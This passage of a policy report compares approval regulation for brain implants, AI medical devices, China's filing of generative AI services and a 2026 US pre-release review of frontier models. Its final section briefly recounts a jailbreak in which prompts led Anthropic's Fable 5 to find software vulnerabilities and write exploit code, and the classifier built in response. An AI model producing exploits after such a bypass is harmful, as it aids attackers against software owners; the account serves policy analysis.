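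China has moved faster on approval. Its regulator has run a special review programme for innovative devices since 2018 and published guidance on classifying brain-computer interfaces in June 2026, according to Qi (2026), in *China’s first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway*. But China puts NEO in its highest risk class, so this compares two systems that both require approval. The devices also differ. NEO reads signals from outside the brain's outer membrane (*China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab*, 2026), whereas Neuralink's threads go into the brain. China's approval of NEO therefore does not mean that it would have approved Neuralink's implant sooner than the FDA.

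Investment grew rapidly around the time of the approval. Chinese brain-computer interface companies raised about $1.4 billion between January and mid-September 2026, nearly four times as much as in all of 2025. A clear route to market may have attracted the money, though government support or general enthusiasm for AI could also explain the increase. Surgeons had implanted only 14 commercial devices in the nearly nine months after approval, so approval has not yet created a mass market.

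### How much of the gap regulation can explain

The FDA's refusal delayed Neuralink's first human trial by about 15 months at most, and the company spent some of that time fixing real problems. It had already spent about six years developing its implant before applying. Pivotal trials and final review cause more delay. The period from pivotal trial to approval is typically nearly five years, but approval rules probably delay the first sale by less than that, because some of the testing would happen anyway.

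The rules may also have discouraged research that would otherwise have started earlier. If Budish and colleagues' estimate for cancer applied to brain implants, an extra five years before sale would reduce research by 30% to 73%, so removing the wait would multiply it by 1.4 to 3.7. Applying a cancer estimate to implants is speculative, but it gives a rough sense of scale. Even multiplied by 3.7, the $1.4 billion that Chinese companies raised would be about $5 billion, a tiny fraction of the spending on AI.

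If regulation delayed NEO by five years, the implant could otherwise have been approved in March 2021, well before ChatGPT was released. But NEO helps a few paralysed patients move their hands. A device that makes healthy people more capable is very different, and would still have been held back by the need for surgery, slow testing and a lack of data. Regulation plausibly explains several years of delay in selling implants to patients and some of the shortage of investment, but probably only a small part of why language models reached a billion people before brain implants reached a thousand.

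### What this implies for frontier models

Premarket approval for frontier models would do little to speed up brain implants, so it would change the order in which the two arrive mainly by delaying the models. The cancer evidence suggests that long trials would also push developers towards products whose benefits they can demonstrate quickly. Regulators could reduce that pressure by accepting early test results, but only if the tests predict how a model behaves in use. Otherwise, they would approve unsafe models sooner.

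## Medical AI and chatbots under device rules

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices with an AI component. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that none of them used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Many millions of people were already asking chatbots about symptoms and medicines. General chatbots fall outside the FDA's review mainly because of their intended use, as their makers sell them as general assistants and make no medical claims for them.

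### How AI devices reach the market

Most authorised AI devices are for radiology, cardiology or neurology. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FDA has usually put them in Class II and cleared them through the 510(k) route. For example, the maker of software that flags possible strokes on brain scans compares it with an earlier product that does much the same thing. Small differences can add up over a long chain of such comparisons, as they did with metal hip implants.

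There is little public evidence from clinical testing of AI medical devices. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024), in *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated*, found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 devices (43%). Only 22 had evidence from a randomised trial. Some firms may have unpublished studies, but hospitals can't read them when choosing a product.

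*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that more testing beforehand might have caught some of the faults. About 6% of the AI devices were recalled, compared with the 11% that Dubin and colleagues found for 510(k) devices in general, but many of the AI devices had not been on sale for long. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. They may test less thoroughly, or their products may be used in more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault.

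### Approving updates in advance

Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves specified changes to a device in advance. In its original application, the firm describes the changes and how it will test them. It can later make them without filing a new 510(k) or a supplement.

Suppose the maker of the stroke software expects to retrain it on scans from new machines. Its plan might name a set of test scans and commit the firm to releasing a new version only if it finds at least 95% of the strokes in them. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, calls this "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". The firm would still need a new application for a version that also looked for tumours.

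The FDA proposed these plans in 2019 and accepted the first ones as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress did not explicitly authorise them until 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance on plans for AI devices in August 2025. The policy therefore took six years to settle, though individual firms could use the plans much sooner.

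### The attempt to certify firms

The FDA also tried assessing software companies instead of their individual products. It began the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot in 2017 with nine firms, including Apple, Samsung and Johnson & Johnson. The agency planned to examine how a firm designed, tested and monitored its software. A firm that did this well would get a shorter review, or none for its lower-risk products, and would share data on how its software performed in use.

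The FDA ended the pilot in 2022, concluding that the approach was impractical under existing law and would need new powers from Congress. Device law sets requirements by type of device, so if the agency created a category with lighter requirements for a certified firm's product, it could not exclude a similar product from an uncertified competitor.

It was also unclear how well a firm's general quality would predict the safety of its next product. An inspector who admired Johnson & Johnson's procedures would not have learned of the design flaw in its subsidiary's ASR hip implant.

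### The same answer with and without a medical claim

Suppose someone describes their chest pain in a typed message and asks whether to go to hospital. An app sold for making that decision is probably a medical device. A general chatbot might give the same answer, perhaps using the same underlying model, without being a medical device, though a wrong answer would be equally dangerous from either.

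The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including software for hospital administration, patient records and healthy living unrelated to disease. It also excluded some clinical decision support, which is software that gives health professionals recommendations about a patient, as long as they can independently review the basis for the advice. That exclusion doesn't cover software for patients or software that analyses medical images, which helps explain why the FDA's list has so many radiology products.

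In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on wellness products and decision support, mostly loosening it. A wristband that estimates blood pressure can now count as a wellness product if its maker offers the readings only for general wellness. Six months earlier, the FDA had warned the wearables company Whoop that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorised device. The agency also said it would not enforce device rules against software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its previous guidance had treated such software as a device. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a partner at the law firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that the rules for software that does count as a device have not changed.

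Far more people probably use general chatbots for health questions than use any specialised medical app. OpenAI said in January 2026 that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. That figure includes questions about diet and exercise, so fewer people were seeking a diagnosis or treatment. In a 2024 survey by the health research organisation KFF, about one in six American adults said they used chatbots for health information at least once a month. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users had used one for mental health.

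### Products designed to avoid review

Levy Friedman said that most generative AI tools on the health market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Companies were concentrating on uses that do not trigger device rules, such as administrative work, while they waited for the FDA to explain what it would require, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". Stern's study of earlier devices similarly found that small firms were less likely to be first with a new kind of product.

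This is avoidance and may also be redirection, but it is one lawyer's impression, and hospitals would buy administrative software under any rules. Erez Kaminski, who runs the compliance software company Ketryx, told the same outlet that some device developers were going ahead with generative AI while others waited, depending on their size and how much risk they would accept.

A firm can also narrow a product until it fits an existing route. Innolitics says that in December 2025 the FDA cleared a language model function made by UpDoc, which seems to contradict the health department's later statement that it had authorised no generative AI device. Innolitics and the department may be describing the product differently. According to Innolitics, the software converses with the patient, but a fixed protocol underlies the conversation.

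Other firms are getting early help from the FDA. In March 2026 the agency gave its "breakthrough" label to RecovryAI's generative AI application for patients. A pilot called TEMPO lets companies collect data from real use before they have premarket authorisation, as developers of general chatbots already do. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

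### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page paper with 26 questions about how to regulate them. The agency says on the paper's web page that it is not even draft guidance and does not address whether the ideas would need new legal powers. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years.

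The FDA proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. These are some of its examples, as Innolitics describes them:

| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acts on its own | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for clot-dissolving stroke treatment |

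Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make a firm instruction count as mere information. Reviewers would also look at whole conversations, since a chatbot may begin with general facts and end by telling the patient what to do. Sending every patient to hospital would count as a harm too.

Covington points out that the FDA does not say which functions are devices, or how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III. Unless the FDA settles which functions are devices, the proposals would not change the regulatory status of the general chatbot asked about chest pain.

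### Testing software like a doctor

The range of possible inputs and outputs for a generative AI device may be too large for the usual testing to be practical, according to the FDA's paper, quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Medical schools have the same problem, since no exam can cover every patient a doctor will meet. The agency is therefore considering a "competency-based" approach, in which a device takes something like a board exam and then shows that it works in more realistic conditions.

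The exam would cover up to ten areas, depending on the product. For example, testers would check whether the device recognises an emergency, admits uncertainty, calculates doses correctly and answers consistently when a question is reworded. They would test the finished product, not the underlying model. Another language model could grade the answers if it were independent of both the device's maker and the underlying model's developer.

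The next stage is clinical confirmation, for which the paper lists five methods:

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes information from past patients |
| Shadow deployment | It runs during real care, but its outputs stay hidden from clinicians |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors consult it |
| Clinician adjudication | Doctors judge its handling of real cases |
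| Prospective study | Researchers follow patients as the device is used, sometimes in a randomised trial |

The cheaper methods have gaps. A past patient's record doesn't contain answers to questions a chatbot would have asked but the doctor didn't. A test that hides the chatbot's outputs can't show how a patient would react to them.

How people use a model can matter more than its medical knowledge. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave nearly 1,300 people descriptions of medical situations. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people using other sources of their choice. The models date from 2024 and newer ones may be easier to use, but testing the models alone would not have revealed the problem.

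For the pass mark, the FDA suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). Suppose the median doctor wrongly sends home 2% of patients who are having heart attacks. A trial would need about 3,100 heart attack patients in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that an equally good device is at most one percentage point worse. Few firms could afford that, so the agency would probably have to rely heavily on simulated cases to test for rare but serious mistakes.

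### Monitoring in exchange for less testing

The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release if the maker monitors the device closely afterwards. Makers might repeat the original exam periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for "drift", a gradual decline in performance.

Innolitics strongly favours this trade. It argues that a premarket study tests one version on one group of patients and can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics helps firms get AI products cleared, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. But its argument fits the evidence from stents, where better data from ordinary use would have made much of the extra trial time unnecessary.

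Monitoring is bad at catching rare, severe errors. Suppose a device makes a dangerous mistake in one conversation in 10,000 and has a million conversations a month. Clinicians who review a random 1,000 each month would find one mistake every ten months on average, by which time the device would have made about 1,000. Reviewers could do better by concentrating on conversations about chest pain or overdoses, but they would still need to know what happened to the patient afterwards, which the maker often cannot see.

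If the FDA relaxed premarket testing in exchange for monitoring after release, it would also need the power to require that monitoring. Otherwise, patients could end up without the protection of either. Congress has told the agency to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee the performance of AI devices after release. Healthcare Dive reported that industry groups opposed universal postmarket requirements in an earlier consultation on monitoring.

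### When the supplier changes the model

Many firms will build devices on another company's language model, which that company may update at any time. A change control plan works for changes the device maker plans itself, but it is less useful if the supplier alters the model without warning, since the device maker may not know about the change.

Device makers could negotiate contracts that keep the model version fixed or require notice of updates. Innolitics also proposes running a standard test every night to detect unannounced changes. Some updates might need only a record in the firm's quality system, while others might need the FDA's permission before use. The agency is asking for advice on which updates belong in each group, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

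The FDA also suggests a voluntary "master file". A model developer would confidentially tell the agency about its model's design, training data and known failures, and device makers could refer to the file in their own applications. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this in MedTech Dive to a supplier of drug capsules that tells the FDA how it makes them without telling the drug company. Filing would not mean that the FDA had approved the model. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and a developer that earns most of its revenue outside medicine might not file.

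### Responses to the paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One dispute is over who should be responsible for a device's performance. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that healthcare provider groups want the makers to be responsible, on the grounds that makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, takes a similar view but thinks hospitals should also vet the tools they use.

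The telemedicine group ATA Action wants the FDA to compare a device with the care a patient would realistically get without it. In rural areas, that could mean a wait of several months or no care at all (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). This is a fair test for patients who have no doctor, but the product would also reach people who have one, and it might replace better care for them.

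The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to measuring general "competency" and asks for tests of specific tasks. It also warns that if small differences between products lead to very different requirements, manufacturers "may design around category boundaries rather than around actual risk". The Chamber is a business federation whose members include device makers and model developers, who would benefit from looser categories, but Levy Friedman's account suggests that the problem already exists at the boundary of what counts as a device.

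Patient advocates are more concerned about products outside that boundary. Luis Gil Abinader of the nonprofit Generation Patient told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health uses.

### AI devices in Europe

*Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices in the USA and Europe* (Muehlematter et al., 2021), the best-known direct count, identified 222 devices that the FDA had authorised between 2015 and early 2020 and 240 with a European CE mark. Of the 124 available in both places, 80 had reached Europe first. These figures do not support the claim, common in opinion pieces, that Europe is well behind the United States in access to medical AI.

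The European count is incomplete because there was no public register. It also ends before the stricter device regulation began to apply in 2021, so it does not measure the effect of the long waits for certification that followed.

The EU's AI Act will eventually apply a second set of rules to some AI medical devices. It treats AI as "high-risk" if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by a notified body. Makers will have to meet further requirements, including on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. The EU has deferred these duties by a year, to August 2028. The European Commission's December 2025 proposal to loosen the device rules would also remove most of the direct overlap between the two laws.

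### What this implies for frontier models

A licensing rule based on intended use would miss much of what people do with a general-purpose model, so a regulator would need to base the rule on what the model can do. Change control plans could spare developers a full review for routine updates, but not for updates that might add capabilities the plan's agreed tests do not measure. A developer's supply contracts would also matter, because thousands of other products may depend on its model and change whenever the model does.

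## China's registration of AI services before release

Chinese regulators avoid the FDA's difficulty with intended use because their rule covers general chatbots, whatever the makers say the chatbots are for. Since August 2023, companies have usually had to pass a safety assessment and file a generative AI service with the government before offering it to the Chinese public. By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed this process.

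### Who has to file

The rule comes from the Interim Measures, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023. AGORA's English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires an assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Officials read this phrase broadly, to cover more than news sites and social networks. *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, a Chinese guide by Cui, Fan and colleagues from January 2026, warns that any service that gives the public information or interacts with the public may count. A test version open to the public also counts.

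The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, has two registration routes for AI services. A company that trained its own model or fine-tuned someone else's needs a full filing, which both provincial and national officials review. A company whose app only calls a model with a completed filing needs a lighter registration through the CAC's local office, which doesn't require a safety assessment report.

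Like 510(k) clearance, the lighter route for apps relies on an earlier decision. But the app has to run on the filed model itself, so small differences cannot build up over successive products as they did with metal hip implants.

### From application to filing number

A company starts with its provincial CAC office, or the city office in Beijing or Shanghai. In Beijing, according to Cui and colleagues, it emails a description of the model, waits in a queue and takes an on-site test before the office gives it the main application form. It then submits the form with a safety assessment report, its user agreement, the rules its data labellers followed, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* also calls for test accounts with and without the company's added content moderation, so officials can see what the model produces on its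 own.

Provincial officials check the documents and test the model. If they are satisfied, they send the application to the national office, which brings in experts, consults other ministries and the police, and tests the model again. The company gets a filing number if it passes and can adjust its model and reapply if it fails.

The Interim Measures do not explicitly require officials to approve a service. They refer to a 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms, under which companies could file up to ten working days after launch. Two scholars drew opposite conclusions from this, which Bit Wise compares in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many firms now only had to register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied, which made the process more like licensing.

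Bit Wise, a pseudonymous author who interviewed Chinese lawyers in spring 2024, found two filing systems operating at once. The older algorithm filing was largely a formality, but the new filing for generative models could involve several rounds of official testing and further fine-tuning. One lawyer said that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later". A law firm account by Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, still describes a "dual filing" requirement. The model filing is approval regulation in practice, because the company must test its product and officials can block the launch.

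### The national standard

Companies base their assessments on a national standard that took effect in November 2025. According to the translation in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), from a research centre at Georgetown University, it lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
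| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subverting state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breaching copyright, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Invading privacy, defamation, endangering health | 20 |
| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unhelpful medical information | 20 |

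The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it at least monthly. People grade the model's answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, and software grades its answers to another sample of at least 1,000. In each sample, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. This pass mark applies to the model's direct output, before any separate filter removes bad answers.

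The model must also pass tests drawn from two further sets of at least 500 questions each, the first of questions it should refuse and the second of questions it should answer. In a sample of at least 300 questions from each set, it must refuse at least 95% of the first and no more than 5% of the second. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a general-purpose model cannot pass by refusing all political questions.

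The rules also cover training data. A company may not use a source if more than 5% of the sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy". For each medium, such as text or images, people must check at least 4,000 items of the final data, and at least 96% of those items must pass.

The company writes and marks these tests itself, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft the standard. Officials also run their own tests but don't publish the questions. CSET's introduction says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are, given the fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies update their models.

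The tests mainly concern political and social content. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130 questions, 850 of them about core socialist values or discrimination. None of the 31 risks is specifically about helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or about a model escaping its developer's control. A model could also give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, which would be far too lenient for such dangers. China's experience is therefore better evidence of how quickly and widely a government can check AI services than of whether the checks would prevent a catastrophe. Officials already have access to the models before release, so they could add other tests later.

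### How many services have filed

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes the number of successful filings. The table combines its latest announcement, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), with earlier figures from Cui and colleagues, Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The 2023 figure is the 2024 total minus the filings added in 2024.

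| Date | Full filings, cumulative | Lighter registrations, cumulative |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 | not available |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 31 March 2025 | 346 | not available |
| 1 November 2025 | 611 | 306 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC completed about 20 full filings a month in 2024, 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Lighter registrations have grown faster, and in September and October 2026 they outnumbered full filings by 224 to 133.

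Most of these services are far from the frontier. The first services from foreign companies to pass, in late 2025, included a Mercedes-Benz voice assistant that uses a model from the Chinese company behind Douyin, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025). Some companies may file partly to get subsidies. Cui and colleagues list dozens of local subsidies tied to filing, including a one-off payment of 1 million yuan (about $140,000) from Beijing's economic development zone.

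The CAC does not publish failed or abandoned applications. Bit Wise cites an estimate by the news outlet 36Kr that only about 45% of China's 305 models had completed a filing by May 2024. The rest had not necessarily failed, since academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to offer them to the public.

### How long it takes

The CAC does not publish processing times. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, estimates that a full filing takes three to six months and a lighter registration two to three. Cui and colleagues suggest allowing five months just to prepare, but this includes cleaning the data and training and tuning the model, much of which a developer would do anyway.

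The first companies to file were clearly delayed. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. Baidu probably spent some of those five and a half months improving the product.

The process was still unsettled in 2024. A lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up with applications and was considering limiting thorough reviews to high-risk models. That August the agency's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process and reduce companies' costs. The CAC has since more than doubled its monthly output, and many more companies now use the lighter route.

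This does not show that the wait has become shorter. If an agency decides twice as many applications but also receives twice as many, each company may wait just as long. People outside the agency cannot tell whether the wait has changed without knowing when companies applied.

Updates seem to involve much less waiting. Under the standard, companies are supposed to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update. The CAC recorded a change to only one existing filing in September and October 2026, though companies must have updated far more than one of the roughly 1,100 services on the list. Some may have filed a new version as a separate service, but most updates apparently go out without another government review.

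### What the rule leaves out

The Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a model of any capability, use it in its own research and sell it abroad, all without filing. Bit Wise suggested that some companies might launch overseas first while they waited for a decision at home, but gave no count of those that did.

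Products sold only to businesses should fall outside the rule if the public cannot use them, but a company that supplies a model to other firms' public apps counts as a provider. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials had also requested filings for some business-only products.

The Interim Measures do not mention open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They regulate services, so publishing a model's weights does not clearly require a filing. Running a public chatbot on those weights does require one. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, from a company that helps foreign firms enter the Chinese market, says that independently deployed models need a full filing. Cui and colleagues list building a service on an unfiled foreign open-weight model as a common mistake. A start-up in Shanghai, for example, could not simply put a chatbot based on Meta's Llama online.

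The registration rule cannot control what happens to a model's weights once they are published. The keyword lists and filters belong to the service, so someone who downloads the model can run it without them. A user in another country may never be subject to Chinese law.

### Enforcement against unregistered services

On 31 July 2023, before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (Xie and Zhao, 2023). The store told developers that they lacked the licences required under earlier rules on synthetic media. The Interim Measures let the CAC ask other agencies to block services based abroad that break the rules.

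Cui and colleagues describe three cases from 2025. In Zhejiang province, a face-swapping app was removed from app stores because its maker had not done the required safety assessment. Officials in Jiangsu found 50 websites and 42 apps that had not filed or registered, and gave their operators a deadline to do so. In Shanghai, officials made the operators of three websites take down their AI functions, but the operators restored them without an assessment. The city's regulator then opened penalty cases, the first time it had used the Interim Measures in this way.

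The penalties are mild. Where no other law sets a punishment, officials can issue a warning or order a correction, and can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Operators caught without a filing often just have to complete one.

Enforcement has since grown. In the first stage of a 2026 campaign, the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke its rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. That total includes violations other than failure to file, and the newsletter's summary does not give the number of unregistered products.

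### Whether registration slowed Chinese models

Chinese developers have moved closer to the American frontier since the rule took effect. In April 2021, about 11 months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, Huawei announced PanGu-α, a Chinese model of similar size. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI released o1, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) writes that R1 placed Chinese models "squarely at the global frontier". By late 2026 the best Chinese models were still only months behind the best publicly available American ones.

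Two pairs of models are a crude measure of the gap, particularly because PanGu-α matched GPT-3 in size but was trained on much less text. Chinese companies might also have caught up faster without registration. But the comparison rules out the simplest prediction, that a compulsory check before release would make a country's developers fall steadily further behind.

Other factors affected the gap over the same period. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, ten months before the Interim Measures took effect, so a comparison of the years before and after 2023 reflects both policies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Other Chinese developers had less money. American private investment in AI was about 12 times China's in 2024, according to Stanford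 University's AI Index. Many researchers from China were working for American companies, as they had long before 2023.

A shortage of chips limits how large a model a company can train and how many experiments it can run. Registration applies later, when the company wants to launch. It could still slow research indirectly by delaying revenue and user feedback, taking up engineers' time or forcing developers to discard useful training data. Nobody seems to have measured these effects.

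Open-weight models offer a rough way to separate the effect of registration from that of limits on training. If registration had been the main obstacle, Chinese companies should have had unreleased models as good as the American ones. They could have published the weights of those models, which does not clearly require a filing. Yet the open-weight models that Alibaba and DeepSeek published in 2023 and early 2024 were also behind the best American models. That points to limits on training rather than delays at the CAC, although revenue lost to those delays could have held back the open models too.

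R1 also reached the public too quickly to have gone through a long review. DeepSeek added the model to its public chatbot on the day it published the weights, and a six-month review would have had to begin before OpenAI previewed o1.

Registration therefore probably delayed some first launches by months, especially in 2023, but had a much smaller effect on how capable Chinese models became. The delay may also have hurt Chinese companies less than it would hurt companies elsewhere. ChatGPT was not officially available in China, so Baidu did not lose its users to OpenAI while it waited.

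### What this implies for frontier models

A government can check hundreds of AI services a year without stopping its developers from catching up, at least if it does not regulate training and exempts most updates from further review. Those exemptions would leave dangerous internal use and capabilities added after the first filing unreviewed. A regulator worried about catastrophic harm would need to review models earlier and set much stricter tests, which would probably take longer than China's.

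## The United States government's review of frontier models in 2026

The United States began reviewing frontier models before release in 2026. Unlike China, which publishes the standard a chatbot must meet before release, it has not published its standard, and officials deny that companies need permission. The government is known to have held back models from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, for about two to three weeks each.

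### How the review began

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director soon met with technology companies and trade groups to discuss the danger. By early May officials were considering whether to require the Pentagon to test any model that federal, state or local governments used, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department also signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

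That month Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug". Just Security, a law and policy site, notes that several people outside government had proposed the same thing.

The order that President Trump planned to sign in May was much weaker than that, because it made review voluntary. He still cancelled the signing a few hours before it was due, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The loudest objection was that review would slow American companies in their race with China. According to the legal site Lawfare, critics also feared that a voluntary system could become a licensing requirement.

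Trump signed a revised order twelve days later, on 2 June. It gave the government up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in the May draft. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

### The terms of the June order

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early.

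The 30 days come before the model goes to those partners. Some news reports, including Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, describe them as 30 days before public release, which makes the process sound shorter than it could be. If a developer handed over a finished model on 1 March, the partners could have it by 31 March, but the order doesn't limit how much longer everyone else might wait.

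The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also very good at hacking. The framework also covers only release, so it gives officials no say over whether a company trains a model or uses it internally.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or permit. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because it applies only to powers the section creates. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, including export controls. The order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

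Before the NSA took charge, the government's main tester of frontier models was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian unit in the Commerce Department. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that the White House curbed CAISI's work in June. CAISI still tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI over the next few weeks, before the new framework was ready.

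### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The United States government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, along with the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations.

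Three days later, Anthropic received a directive that used export controls to bar every foreign national from both models. The ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and it included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

The letter gave no details of the government's security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had received only verbal evidence that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak). It objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, and that the same standard would stop every frontier developer from releasing anything. The government may have tried to get Fable withdrawn before it issued the directive. Bove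 (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw it voluntarily.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found prompts that made Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's much weaker Haiku 4.5.

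If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable did little to stop attackers, who could have used any of the eight. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But the government has not published its own assessment, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials disagreed about the evidence or knew of something worse.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, and reports that the classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

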